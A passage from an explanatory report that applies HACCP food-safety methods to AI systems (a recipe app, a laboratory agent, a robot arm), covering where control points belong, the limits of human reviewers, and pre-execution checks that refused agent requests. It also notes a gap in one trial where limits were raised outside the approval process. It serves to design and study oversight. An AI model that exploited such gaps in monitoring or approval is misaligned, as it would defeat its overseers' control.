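2. Does a specific control measure for the hazard exist at this step? If no, the step is not a CCP, and the team looks at later steps. If yes, go on.
3. Will a later step prevent or eliminate the hazard, or reduce it to an acceptable level? If yes, that later step should be the CCP. If no, go on.
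4. Can this step do so? If yes, it is a CCP. If no, the business must modify the step, the process or the product.

If two steps control a hazard only in combination, both are CCPs. If the team reaches the end of the process without finding a CCP for a significant hazard, it has to change the process or product and analyse the hazards again.

For the chicken patty, the factory could test deliveries of raw chicken and reject the worst, so a specific control exists at the receiving step. But the oven will kill the *Salmonella* later, so receiving isn't a CCP. At the oven, the answer to question 3 is no, because chilling slows bacteria without killing them. The oven can kill them, so it is the CCP.

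Some practitioners dislike the new tree. One commenter on HACCP Mentor calls question 1 nonsense, arguing that a significant hazard is by definition one that prerequisites can't control. Codex doesn't define the term that way, and allows good hygiene alone to control some significant hazards. Another commenter complains that question 3 distracts the team from the step it is assessing. Amanda Evans-Lara, who replies for the site, answers that if a later step can control the hazard, control is critical at that later step. Question 3 matters most for AI systems, because a developer can add a check at almost every stage between a request and a machine.

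### From request to physical result

The three running cases can share one chain of seven stages. An output filter is software that classifies a model's text or plan as safe or unsafe before release. A pre-execution check examines a proposed action before it reaches the machine that would carry it out.

| Stage | Recipe app | Laboratory agent | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | Customer lists chicken thighs and a lemon | Chemist asks for dilutions, each warmed for half an hour | Someone asks for the hot pan to go on the counter |
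| Model generation | Ingredients and method | Procedure and machine commands | Path for the arm |
| Output filter | Screens the text for unsafe ingredients | Screens the procedure for dangerous mixtures | Screens the plan for unsafe goals |
| Human review | The cook reads it, but nobody at the company does | Optional | None, because there is no time |
| Pre-execution check | None | Control software compares commands with the laboratory's limits | Controller compares the path with speed limits and forbidden zones |
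| Machine and interlock | Pan and hob, with no sensor in the meat | Heater with a cut-out at one fixed temperature | Sensor stops the arm when a person comes close |
| Physical result | Someone eats the chicken | Sealed vials warm up | The pan crosses the kitchen |

### Applying the tree to the laboratory

Take the hazard of a sealed vial that bursts because the agent set the heater above the solvent's boiling point. Suppose the laboratory works with several solvents, from acetone, which boils at 56 °C, to toluene, which boils at about 111 °C. The heater's cut-out switches it off at 105 °C, which leaves room for work with toluene. The worksheet could then look like this:

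| Step | 1. Prerequisites enough? | 2. Specific control here? | 3. Will a later step control it? | 4. Can this step control it? | CCP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemist's request | No | Yes: the form accepts only listed solvents | Yes: the pre-execution check | – | No |
| Agent writes the procedure | No | Yes: its instructions give a maximum for each solvent | Yes: the pre-execution check | – | No |
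| Output filter | No | Yes: it flags sealed, hot solvents | Yes: the pre-execution check | – | No |
| Human review, if required | No | Yes: a chemist reads the settings | Yes: the pre-execution check | – | No |
| Pre-execution check | No | Yes: it refuses any setting above the solvent's maximum | No: the cut-out acts too late for acetone | Yes | **Yes** |
| Heater and cut-out | No | No: the cut-out can't tell acetone from toluene | – | – | No |
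| Vials warm up | No | No | – | – | No |

The team can't answer question 3 for the early steps until it knows what the later steps can do, so the table is easier to fill in from the bottom up.

Which step is the CCP depends on the equipment. If the laboratory used only acetone, it could lower the cut-out temperature and make the cut-out the CCP. A locked enclosure strong enough to contain flying glass would protect people at an even later step, whatever temperature the agent chose.

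The same hazard can also have a cause that no existing step controls. Suppose the agent sends a safe setting, but the heater's thermostat sticks and the block keeps getting hotter. The pre-execution check passes the command because the setting is safe, and the cut-out still trips too late for acetone. The laboratory therefore has to modify the process, perhaps by adding a second temperature probe that cuts the power at the maximum for whichever solvent is loaded.

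The check should also identify the vial's contents from the laboratory's own records, such as a barcode on the bottle. If it relies on the agent's description and the agent has confused acetone with toluene, it will approve the wrong temperature. The CCP can still fail if the label is wrong.

### Why control belongs near the machine

Under question 3, an early step isn't a CCP if a later step will control the hazard. A model comes early in the chain, so if there is an adequate control nearer to the machine, the CCP is at that control rather than in the model, however reliable the model is.

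One practical reason to put the check at the heater is that errors can arise after the model has finished, for example when software gets a conversion from microlitres to millilitres wrong or a chemist loads the wrong bottle. By the time a command reaches the heater, the temperature is also a number that software can compare with a limit, whereas earlier it may be a phrase in a paragraph. A check at the heater also covers commands from any source, including a chemist typing by hand. *Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of chemistry agents, makes the related point that a mistake in text can carry through into a physical experiment, so safety has to be a requirement of the whole system.

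A late check can miss hazards because it may have very little context. For example, a pipetting robot might receive a command to move 5 mL from one position to another. The volume is within limits, but nothing in the command shows that one position holds bleach and the other acid. To catch this, the check needs a record of what every container holds, including anything added in earlier steps.

Researchers have also tried to limit a laboratory agent by withholding information from it. *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents* (2025) describes an agent that runs an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface with a very fine probe. The team withheld the documentation for delicate operations, such as laser alignment, and left those operations to trained experts. This makes a bad command less likely, but the model may have learned the instructions elsewhere. A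 controller that blocks the command would work even in that case.

For the robot arm, the tree puts the CCP at the interlock, the only control that can react to a person once the arm is moving. But a stopped arm still holds a hot pan that someone could walk into, and a sudden stop might splash hot oil. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) proposes guardrails that predict a bad outcome and steer towards a safe one instead of only refusing, though all its tests were simulations, including one of driving. A kitchen could also modify the process by putting a locking lid and an insulated cover on the pan before the arm lifts it.

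### A thermometer in a stranger's kitchen

The argument for late control is hard to apply to the recipe app because the last step that can kill *Salmonella* is cooking, which happens in a kitchen the developer never sees.

Langsrud, Sørheim and colleagues (2020), in *Cooking chicken at home*, used HACCP to analyse how people prepare chicken and identified cooking as a CCP. They filmed 75 households in five European countries and surveyed 3,969. About half of those surveyed judged chicken by its colour inside and 39% by its texture, while only a minority used a thermometer. In the laboratory, the researchers injected chicken with *Salmonella* and *Campylobacter*. The meat changed colour below 60 °C, when the heat had killed less than 99.9% of the bacteria, which isn't enough if the meat is heavily contaminated. Even at 70 °C in the centre, some bacteria survived on surfaces that weren't touching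 the pan.

American cooks don't seem much more careful. In *Self-Reported Food Handling Behaviors of U.S. Consumers While Grilling Poultry and Meat*, only about a fifth of respondents had used a thermometer the last time they grilled.

The tree identifies cooking as the CCP because cooking can control the hazard. But a CCP also needs someone to monitor it and act on a bad reading, and the developer can do neither. If the developer answers "yes" to question 3 for the step where the model writes the recipe, it is relying on cooks to use a thermometer, which most don't.

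Human recipe writers have the same problem, and most have handled it badly. *Evaluating food safety risk messages in popular cookbooks* (Levine, Chaifetz and Chapman, 2017) examined 29 cookbooks from the *New York Times* bestseller lists and found 1,497 recipes in which a cook could usefully measure the temperature of the meat, fish or eggs. Only 123 of them (8.2%) gave a temperature to reach, and 89 of those temperatures were correct. The other 34 were unsafe, according to North Carolina State University's *Cookbooks Give Readers (Mostly) Bad Advice On Food Safety*.

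Nearly all the recipes (99.7%) gave a subjective sign that the food was done, such as its colour. The most common indicator was cooking time, given in 44% of recipes. It is unreliable because the time needed depends on the size of the piece, its starting temperature and the oven. A recipe app that gives a time but no temperature does what most bestselling cookbooks do. If its model was trained on books like these, the training data contained far more cooking times than temperatures.

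The baseline is higher for poultry alone. *Recipes for Determining Doneness in Poultry Do Not Provide Appropriate Information* (Chambers, Godwin and Terry, 2018) looked at 474 poultry recipes from books, magazines, websites and blogs, and about a third of them gave a temperature. These studies don't cover AI recipes, but a developer could easily run the same count on its own app's recipes.

### What the app's developer can still control

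The easiest improvement is to put the safety instruction in the recipe. In *Recipe Modification Improves Food Safety Practices during Cooking of Poultry* (Godwin, Maughan and colleagues, 2016), 186 people were observed cooking a chicken breast and a turkey burger, some from recipes with safety instructions and some from recipes without. When the recipe told people to use a thermometer, 85% did, compared with 20 to 30% of the others. A few words in a recipe can therefore make a large difference, though these cooks knew they were being watched. McDonald, a former Penn State Extension educator, reproduces suitable wording for grilled chicken: "Cook until internal temperature reaches 165°F as measured with a food thermometer."

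Ordinary software can add this line to every recipe that contains raw poultry and block any recipe without it, so the developer doesn't have to rely on the model to include it. The release of the recipe is the last step the developer can monitor, which makes it the natural place for a CCP in the developer's own plan. It is a much weaker CCP than the factory's oven, though. About 15% of the people who received the instruction still didn't use a thermometer.

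If that isn't good enough, the rule about modifying the product applies. The app could ask whether the customer has a thermometer and, if not, offer a recipe that uses ready-cooked chicken. It could also restrict the ingredients it accepts, for example by leaving out raw poultry. The strictest option is to let the model choose only from recipes that a test kitchen has cooked and change only details that don't affect the hazard. It could replace thyme with rosemary, for example, but not thin strips of chicken with whole thighs. The app would then lose much of the novelty that made a generative model attractive.

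American regulators faced a similar problem with frozen stuffed chicken, such as chicken Kiev. The producer heats it only enough to set the breading, so it looks cooked while the chicken inside is raw. FSIS, the US Department of Agriculture's food inspection service, reports that these products were associated with up to 14 outbreaks and about 200 illnesses since 1998, and that repeated improvements to the labels didn't reduce illness. *Salmonella As an Adulterant in Not Ready-To-Eat Breaded Stuffed Chicken Products* (2024) sets out the agency's decision to treat the products as adulterated if they contain at least one colony-forming unit of *Salmonella* per gram, roughly one live bacterium or clump. The rule was due to take effect a year later. USDA explains that a producer may not use a batch of chicken that fails the standard, so the control happens before the product is made and doesn't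 depend on the cook.

### A laboratory agent that can only propose

A laboratory has a big advantage over a recipe app because it owns the machines. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in Toronto that uses this advantage. Its agent proposes which chemical samples to measure on an instrument that separates a mixture and identifies its components by mass, but only the laboratory's own software can authorise a measurement.

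Before a series of measurements, called a campaign, a researcher approves its objective, method and sample volume, the number of injections into the instrument, and the samples the agent may use. The researcher also has to turn on a separate switch that lets the agent act. After that, the agent doesn't need permission for each measurement, but every request goes through several checks:

1. Software around the agent compares the request with the approved limits and confirms that nobody has pressed the emergency stop.
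2. The laboratory's server confirms that the sample exists and belongs to the right project.
3. A service on the instrument's own computer checks the method against an approved list and confirms that the instrument is free and its queue has room.
4. Once the request is in, the software checks the instrument's status for a failed launch.

Liu and colleagues tried this on a plate of 28 samples, most of them from tests of ways to make a dye. The agent made 465 calls to its software tools, and the checks refused or deferred 12. One refusal stopped an injection that the agent had requested before the researcher turned on the switch. The other 11 involved duplicate campaigns, repeated requests, samples already in the queue, competition for the instrument and a full queue. The agent never used an unapproved method or exceeded its injection limit. It submitted 13 samples during the longest stretch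 without a message from the researcher, which lasted almost eight and a half hours.

The agent could still do useful work under the restrictions. In the real campaign the researcher asked for every sample, so Liu and colleagues ran 23 further campaigns on a simulated instrument that returned the stored results. In every campaign that allowed eight or more injections, the agent, running on Claude Opus 5, found the best reaction. It typically measured that reaction at about the seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. These results come from one plate and one model, and the comparison didn't include other sensible search methods.

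The trial provides more limited evidence about safety, because the 12 refusals mostly prevented wasted work. People had designed and prepared the reactions, so the agent chose among existing samples. Liu and colleagues describe the checks as "operational rather than chemical", meaning they control which requests reach the instrument but don't assess whether an experiment is hazardous. They suggest adding a chemical safety assessment before the researcher approves the limits. The laboratory in case (b) would also need its check on each solvent's maximum temperature.

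The trial also exposed a way around the controls. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every sample to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went straight into the database, outside the approval process. The campaign used only 20 injections, but in a HACCP plan, the ability to change a limit without approval would be a serious gap.

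Nobody used the emergency stop during the trial. It is designed to block new requests but let a running injection finish. That is reasonable for a measurement, but a stop button that waits for the current step to finish could be useless when a heating block holds a sealed vial of acetone.

### Can a human reviewer be a CCP?

In Toronto, a researcher approved the limits once. Many other systems require a person to approve individual actions or whole procedures. *PRISM* (2026) notes that some prominent chemistry agents rely on human involvement or manual verification for safety before anything runs. In the laboratory table, human review wasn't a CCP because a later check controlled the hazard. A laboratory without that check might want the reviewer to control the hazard instead.

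The evidence on how well people catch errors is discouraging. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that human experts scored 38.4% on a test of finding and correcting deliberate errors in biological laboratory protocols. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the errors researchers had planted. They caught 55% of the largest errors and 29% of the smallest, and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

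Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested approval prompts by asking 80 volunteers to approve or deny 960 actions by an office agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. For example, the agent might ask to send an approved recipient a file containing data that the user had said not to share. With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. With the best of four designs, which restated the user's instruction and explained the combined effect of the agent's steps, they still approved 24.2%. They also refused slightly more of the legitimate requests and took about twice as long.

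Most of that improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell to 32.5% with a plain log of the same facts, and the further gain from organising those facts better was statistically uncertain. Unsafe requests were also far more common than in most workplaces, which may have kept the volunteers alert.

People are worse at catching a machine's errors when they have learned to trust it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Experience helped, but hiring an expert wouldn't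 make the review dependable.

Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in about 7% of assessments. That is a share of all 560 AI-assisted assessments, including those where the advice was right, so it can't be compared directly with the radiologists' figures. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured errors from following wrong AI advice at 9.0% in the general public and 3.9% in cadets at the US military academy. Effort also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work.

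Asking a reviewer for more approvals can make each one a less effective check. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. In the second system, which looks safer, the reviewer is tired and used to clicking "approve" by the three-hundredth routine request. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity have called approval fatigue a core vulnerability.

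Even a reviewer who never gets tired may not add as much as expected. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a person checking an AI's drafts. Suppose a draft contains an error with probability *q*, and finding an error takes *κ* minutes on average, so that after *V* minutes of checking the chance of still having missed it is e^(−V/κ). An error costs *R* minutes to fix if the reviewer finds it and *c* minutes if it escapes. Leaving out a constant, the expected cost is

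V + q · e^(−V/κ) · (c − R).

The reviewer keeps checking until another minute costs more than it is likely to save, which happens when

q · e^(−V/κ) = κ / (c − R).

The left-hand side is the share of drafts whose error escapes, and the right-hand side doesn't contain *q*. So as the AI improves, a sensible reviewer spends less time checking, and the share of drafts with an escaped error stays the same. With Lijo's example values (κ = 5, R = 10, c = 600), that share is about 0.85%. The reviewer spends about 12 minutes on each draft if the AI errs in 10% of them, and about four minutes if it errs in 2%. Escaped errors become rarer only once the AI's error rate is below 0.85%, when the reviewer stops checking altogether.

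This is a theoretical model with no new data on people, and it assumes that the reviewer knows the AI's error rate. A reviewer who thinks the AI is better than it is will check too little and miss more errors. Still, it is a reason not to treat a better AI model and a human reviewer as independent protections. Making errors easier to find does help, for instance by displaying the heater setting next to the solvent's boiling point.

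HACCP does use people at CCPs, including the operator who probes the patties, and Codex allows limits that staff observe by eye, such as a pump setting. But the operator only has to read a number and compare it with 74 °C. A reviewer with a two-page procedure has to notice what is wrong with it, possibly after reading dozens of others that day, and the evidence does not suggest that people do this reliably enough for a CCP.

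A person could serve as a CCP in the laboratory if the task were equally narrow, such as checking that the heater setting is below the maximum printed on each vial's label. Software can usually make that comparison more consistently. The chemist's time is better spent deciding which solvents belong on the approved list and what each maximum should be, since those decisions come up rarely enough for the chemist to make them carefully.

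## Critical limits: the measurable line between safe and unsafe

A critical limit is the value an operator uses to judge whether a control point is working. Codex Alimentarius defines it as an observable or measurable criterion that separates acceptable from unacceptable food. Examples include the patty factory's 74 °C and the laboratory's maximum temperature for each solvent.

Some steps need more than one limit. Heat treatments, for example, commonly have one for temperature and one for time. Other limits use acidity, moisture, flow rate or conveyor belt speed. A limit can also be non-numeric, such as the correct allergen label on a packet, because staff can see whether it is there.

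Codex requires scientific evidence for each limit, but the business doesn't have to run the experiments itself. A company that roasts nuts can use the oven manufacturer's tests of time, temperature and depth of nuts if those tests match its own product and process.

### The arithmetic of cooking

Cooking has some of the best-understood critical limits. At a constant temperature, heat kills roughly the same fraction of the surviving bacteria in each minute. Food scientists describe this with the D-value, the time it takes to kill 90% of a particular bacterium in a particular food at a particular temperature. Each tenfold drop in numbers is a "one-log" reduction. If a food starts with N0 bacteria and N survive after time t, then

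log10(N0/N) = t/D.

A six-log reduction therefore takes six times D and cuts a million bacteria to one. Bacteria die faster at higher temperatures, and the z-value is the number of degrees that makes D ten times shorter:

D(T) = D(ref) × 10^((Tref − T)/z).

By long-standing convention, two minutes at 70 °C gives a six-log reduction in *Listeria monocytogenes*, so D is 20 seconds at that temperature. If z is 7.5 °C, then D at 75 °C is 20 × 10^(−5/7.5), or about 4.3 seconds, and the same six-log reduction takes about 26 seconds.

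The NSW Food Authority's *Use of in-pack pasteurisation to reduce the risk of Listeria contamination* (2019), a guide for Australian meat businesses, gives the same two times. They come from a report by MLA, an Australian livestock industry body, which calculated them from a reference D-value in the same way. The match confirms the reference values and the arithmetic, but it isn't separate experimental evidence.

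The guide's table also shows that whether a temperature is high enough depends on how long the meat stays at it. A six-log reduction takes 35 seconds at 74 °C and 88 seconds at 71 °C. The patty from batch 14 that reached only 71 °C might have been safe if it had stayed that hot for 88 seconds, but the operator had no record of the time and was right to hold the batch. The factory's limit of 74 °C doesn't specify a time, so the factory needs evidence of how long patties from that oven stay at that temperature.

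Log reductions at different temperatures add together. With the same D and z, a minute at 68 °C gives a 1.6-log reduction and another 30 seconds at 72 °C gives 2.8. The total is 4.4, so this food would miss a six-log target even though it was heated above 70 °C.

Better data can change the limit. The two-minute convention came from a 1989 publication that drew on tests with chicken, beef steak and carrot. Horn, Olsen and colleagues (2015), in *Standardising D and Z values for cooking raw meat*, analysed 1,348 D-values from raw meat for the New Zealand government. To be cautious, they used the 95th percentile at each temperature, which allows for unusually heat-resistant strains. For *Listeria*, they recommended 2.4 minutes at 70 °C and a z-value of 6.25 °C. The change at 70 °C is small, but at 60 °C the required time rises from 44 minutes to 91, because a change in z has more effect further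 from the reference temperature.

The six-log target is partly a policy choice. New Zealand's Ministry for Primary Industries (2021) recommends it for chilled ready-to-eat food with a shelf life of five days or more, and accepts a different target if a producer shows that its raw materials carry more or fewer bacteria. Food that meets the limit is safe enough by an agreed standard, but it is not sterile. If every patty started with 1,000 *Listeria* cells, a six-log reduction would leave about one surviving cell per thousand patties.

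### Why a temperature works

Cooking temperature makes a good critical limit because it meets four conditions:

- **Known cause:** live bacteria make people ill, and heat kills them.
- **Quick measurement:** a thermometer reading can stand in for a slow laboratory culture.
- **Stable relation:** the same time and temperature kill about the same share of bacteria each time.
- **Safe side:** more heat never makes the bacteria more dangerous, so everything above the line is acceptable.

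These conditions are an inference from the cooking example, and Codex doesn't set them out as a test.

The relation between temperature and how many bacteria die holds only within limits. Horn and colleagues warn against using their values without further checks for meat that is more than 30% fat, for acidic or dried meat, or for microwave cooking. They give no values below 55 °C, because the data there are sparse and no longer fit the formula. The Ministry for Primary Industries adds that bacteria resist heat better as food dries, so the hottest part of an oven can sometimes kill the fewest bacteria.

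The operator also has to measure in the right place. The Ministry's temperatures apply to the slowest-heating point in the food, and the cooker's setting is not a substitute for measuring there. If that point is hard to reach, the operator can measure elsewhere and allow for the difference, for example by requiring 77 °C at an accessible spot to ensure 75 °C at the slowest-heating point.

### A score from a text filter

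An output filter typically scores text, say from 0 to 1, and blocks it if the score is above a threshold such as 0.8. Like a critical limit, this threshold applies to a number that is available almost immediately. But the score measures how closely the text resembles examples that people labelled as unsafe, not any physical property of the food or chemicals.

Two recipes for roast chicken thighs might be identical except that one gives a cooking time of 40 minutes and the other 14. A general-purpose filter may give them nearly the same score, although the second could leave *Salmonella* alive. Unlike a thermometer reading, the score can also depend on wording, so it may change when a chemist translates a procedure into German even though the chemistry stays the same.

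The filter's threshold also has no physical meaning. If the operator lowers it from 0.8 to 0.6, the filter will block more dangerous text and more harmless text, and the operator has to decide how much harmless text it is acceptable to block to catch more of the dangerous text. The patty factory makes a similar choice when it sets its target for killing bacteria, but it can calculate how many more bacteria an extra degree will kill.

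The operator could still test the threshold by having experts work out what would physically happen if someone followed each of several thousand outputs. Finding almost no dangerous outputs below 0.8 would be real evidence for the threshold, though it takes many tests to show that a failure is rare. The evidence would apply only to outputs like those tested. A new version of the model or a new group of users could lead to different outputs, much as a fattier meat would fall outside the range that Horn and colleagues studied.

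Two recent papers on automated laboratories give a more basic reason for not relying on text, which is that a correctly written command may still be unsafe to carry out. *Safe-SDL* (Zhang, Que and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap". *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code alone can't show whether a command is safe, because that depends on the current state of the equipment, such as how much liquid is in each container.

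A filter can still remove plainly dangerous requests before they reach later checks, so it is useful in much the same way as a prerequisite programme. Some features of text can also serve as proper critical limits. For example, software can check the app's poultry recipes for the exact wording of the thermometer instruction, much as a worker checks that a packet has the right allergen label. The evidence for this limit has to show how many cooks follow the instruction.

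### Limits on what a laboratory machine may do

Limits on a machine's actions are much closer to the cooking example. *Safe-SDL* proposes a way of writing them for self-driving laboratories. It represents the state of the laboratory as a list of numbers, x, which includes temperatures, pressures, the positions of equipment and the amounts of material. Each limit is a function c_i, and the laboratory may operate only in states where

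c_i(x) ≤ 0 for every limit i.

Suppose the heating block in case (b) holds sealed vials of acetone, which boils at 56 °C. If the hottest vial can be 4 °C warmer than the block's sensor and the sensor can be wrong by 1 °C, the highest safe reading is 51 °C. The limit is then c = T − 51, where T is the reading. The allowance for error lowers the limit here, but it raised the limit for the factory's oven.

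Zhang and colleagues also limit how fast the laboratory can approach a limit, using a control barrier function. The remaining margin, h, is 51 − T here. In the simplest version, the margin may shrink no faster than γh, where γ is a constant the designer chooses. If γ is 0.1 per minute, the block may warm by 1 °C a minute when it is 10 °C below the limit, but by only 0.1 °C a minute when it is 1 °C below. This works only if the controller has enough influence over the temperature. A block that can heat but not cool can't counteract a reaction that produces its own heat.

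*Safe-SDL* describes an example of such a reaction. An AI planner proposed adding all of a catalyst at once. A simulation predicted that the temperature would spike to 300 °C, beyond what the reactor could handle, so the safety software rejected the command and prompted the planner to add the catalyst more slowly. The planner revised the plan to add it drop by drop over 30 minutes, and the new plan passed.

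Both plans might have met a limit on the amount of catalyst, since the danger came from the speed. The software had to check the predicted temperature throughout the reaction, and the accuracy of that prediction depends on the simulation. Zhang and colleagues outline the case without naming the reaction, so it explains the method but doesn't show how reliable it is.

Delley and colleagues at Google built VERID, a working system around a pipetting robot. VERID keeps an up-to-date digital model of the robot's workspace. Before the robot runs a set of commands, VERID tries them on a copy of the model and rejects any that break its limits. The table lists the kinds of limit VERID encodes, examples (partly from the paper and partly invented), and problems that each kind could miss.

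| Limit | Example | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Container capacity | No more than 15.7 mL in one compartment of a trough | The right volume of the wrong liquid |
| Clearance | The pipette tips must fit inside the trough | Someone has moved the trough since the last update |
| Shaking speed | No faster than the plate's rated maximum | A loose lid |
| Chemical compatibility | No bleach in a container that holds acid | A mislabelled bottle |

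In one test, the agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips span at least 72.0 mm and the trough is 71.2 mm long, so VERID rejected the command. The agent switched to seven tips, which span 63.0 mm. A person reading the procedure could easily have missed the 0.8 mm difference. The limit meets all four conditions: a collision can damage the equipment, software can compare the two lengths instantly, the dimensions don't change from run to run, and a narrower set of tips fits.

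Another test shows how a procedure can stay within every encoded limit and still produce the wrong result. The agent diluted dyes in 11 steps, each meant to halve the concentration. The commands passed the simulation, but the robot placed its tips at the bottom of the wells, where dense dye had settled. For three of the four dyes, each step diluted the liquid by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.5. If the factor were 1.45 every time, the last sample would be about 34 times stronger than intended, which could matter a great deal if the compound were toxic.

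The volumes in the commands were correct, but they were a poor indicator of concentration. The agent detected the problem afterwards from measurements of the dyes, and a human operator found the cause on video. Raising the tips by 1.5 mm and mixing the liquid from bottom to top brought the average factor to between 1.92 and 1.99. A laboratory working with a hazardous compound might therefore want a second limit on the measured concentration of the finished sample.

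Direct measurements can mislead too. *Safe-SDL* describes an AI-directed synthesis that made an unexpected by-product as well as the intended compound. Both had the same mass, so the mass spectrometer couldn't distinguish them, and the system continued as if the synthesis had worked. The experiment failed but caused no immediate harm to anyone. The remedy was to add a second measurement, nuclear magnetic resonance, which can distinguish molecules of the same mass.

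VERID's three case studies used only food dye and water. They provide good evidence that software can enforce limits on volume and geometry, but they didn't use reactive substances to test the rules on chemical compatibility.

### Distance, force and pressure near robots

Robot makers already have numerical limits for machines that work near people. The main standard for industrial robot installations is ISO 10218-2, which the International Organization for Standardization revised last year (ISO, 2025). The new edition of ISO 10218 incorporates ISO/TS 15066, previously a separate specification for robots that share a workspace with people, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*.

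One option is to set a minimum distance between the robot and people. Suppose someone walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 metres a second, and the arm takes half a second to stop, moving another 20 cm towards them. The person covers 80 cm in that time, so the arm must start braking when they are at least a metre away, plus a margin for sensor error. Distance makes a good critical limit because a sensor can measure it quickly and a greater distance is safer. How often the sensor fails to detect a person has to be addressed separately.

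The other option is to allow contact but keep it gentle. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains that this requires limits on both force and pressure. A sharp edge concentrates force on a small area, so it can hurt even when the force is low. A padded surface spreads the force, but a hard enough push can still injure deeper tissue or knock someone over. A robot that exceeds either limit fails the test.

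IFA's *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022), from the insurers' research institute, works through an example for hands and arms. The limits for the back of the hand are 250 N of force and 205 N/cm² of pressure. For the arm, they are 150 N and 145 N/cm². If an edge touched the hand over 0.1 cm², a force of about 20 N would reach the pressure limit. The engineer measures the contact with a padded, spring-loaded instrument and, if the reading is too high, can reduce the robot's speed and repeat the test. The limits apply to an instrument of a stated stiffness, so they can't simply be copied to another setup.

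These numbers rest on weaker evidence than the cooking temperatures do. DGUV based its limits on research into when people begin to feel pain. Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute, found only a few studies of impacts on people and concluded that the literature couldn't supply the limits it was looking for. The limits for a brief knock in ISO/TS 15066 are instead scaled up from those for clamping, where the robot traps part of the body. IFA's later figures draw on newer experiments, but IFA still calls them idealised reference values. ISO makes its annex on separation distance mandatory but offers its annex on contact limits as guidance.

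DGUV recommends repeating the contact measurements after a change to the robot's program. An AI system that generates a new path for a robot arm at every request effectively changes the program each time, and nobody can repeat the measurements before each movement. The engineer can instead fix the maximum speed, the load, the shape of the gripper and the zone where the arm may move, then measure the worst contacts possible within those bounds. The motion controller can check each new path against the bounds before the arm moves.

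Even then, force and pressure limits don't suit the hot pan in case (c), because a pan at 180 °C can burn someone who barely touches it. The useful limits are the distance between the pan and the person and the temperature of any surface they could touch.

ISO 10218-2 excludes consumer robots for household use, and DGUV's guidance also leaves out household robots. The ISO standard doesn't cover hazards from processing food or from carrying dangerous loads such as acids or molten metal, so it applies to a laboratory robot arm but not to the danger from acid in its gripper. A company that puts an arm in a home kitchen can borrow these methods, but it has to produce its own evidence for the limits.

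### When no single number works

Some hazards depend on who is present. A peanut sauce that is safe for one guest can kill another who is allergic to peanuts, so no property of the sauce alone separates safe from unsafe. Food producers therefore label the allergen and leave the decision to the buyer. Codex treats the correct label as the critical limit because staff can check it without knowing who will eat the food.

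A recipe app can go further by asking about allergies and setting a limit that no ingredient contains anything on the user's list. Ordinary software would need a good ingredient database to check this, since pesto often contains nuts and Worcestershire sauce usually contains anchovies. The app should still name the allergens at the top of the recipe in case the user is cooking for someone else. It can't prevent cross-contact in the kitchen, such as from a knife used earlier for peanut butter.

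It is harder to set a critical limit for a robot holding a knife. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reports that Roberta Nelson Shea, of the robot maker Universal Robots, asked whether a force-limited robot is acceptable near people if it is handling a knife. The contact limits don't cover knives, because the experiments behind them used blunt and semi-sharp objects. For a blade, the aim has to be no contact, which means a guard, a sheath or a minimum distance.

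A child entering the room can make that distance wrong. Children may run or reach for the blade. An arm working at the height of an adult's hands may also be level with a child's face, and DGUV says the layout should generally rule out contact with the head. The robot could use one distance for trained adults and a larger one for everyone else, but it would then have to tell them apart. A simpler limit is to keep the blade covered whenever anyone else is in the room. This would make the robot less useful in a busy kitchen, but a sensor would only have to detect a person.

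When nobody has run a reaction before, the relation between the settings and the harm is unknown. *Safe-SDL* recommends cautious assumptions about how much heat a new reaction might release, with tight restrictions until experiments provide better data. It also recommends limiting the total energy available, so that even a complete cooling failure does no serious damage. An energy limit is particularly useful for very fast processes, such as one technique for making materials that passes 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds, too quickly for anyone to intervene.

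For a new reaction, the laboratory could turn this into a limit on quantity. If a reaction releases heat Q into a mass m of solvent with heat capacity C, and none of the heat escapes, the temperature rises by

ΔT = Q/(m × C).

Suppose a chemist assumes that the reaction releases at most 400 kilojoules per mole. With 0.01 moles in 100 g of a solvent that takes 2 joules to warm each gram by 1 °C, the temperature could rise by at most 20 °C. Starting at 25 °C, the mixture would reach no more than 45 °C, which is below the boiling point of acetone. With ten times the reactants, the same calculation gives a maximum rise of 200 °C.

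The pre-execution check could therefore cap any untested reaction at 0.01 moles in at least 100 g of solvent, and a chemist could raise the cap after measuring the heat. The limit depends on the assumed maximum of 400 kilojoules, which could be wrong. It also covers only heat, so the first run should take place in a fume cupboard in case the reaction gives off a toxic gas.

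## Monitoring and corrective action

A critical limit protects people only if somebody measures against it and acts when a reading falls outside it. Codex Alimentarius recommends continuous monitoring where possible. Where it isn't possible, the business has to measure often enough to discover a failure while it can still separate the affected food.

### How often to measure

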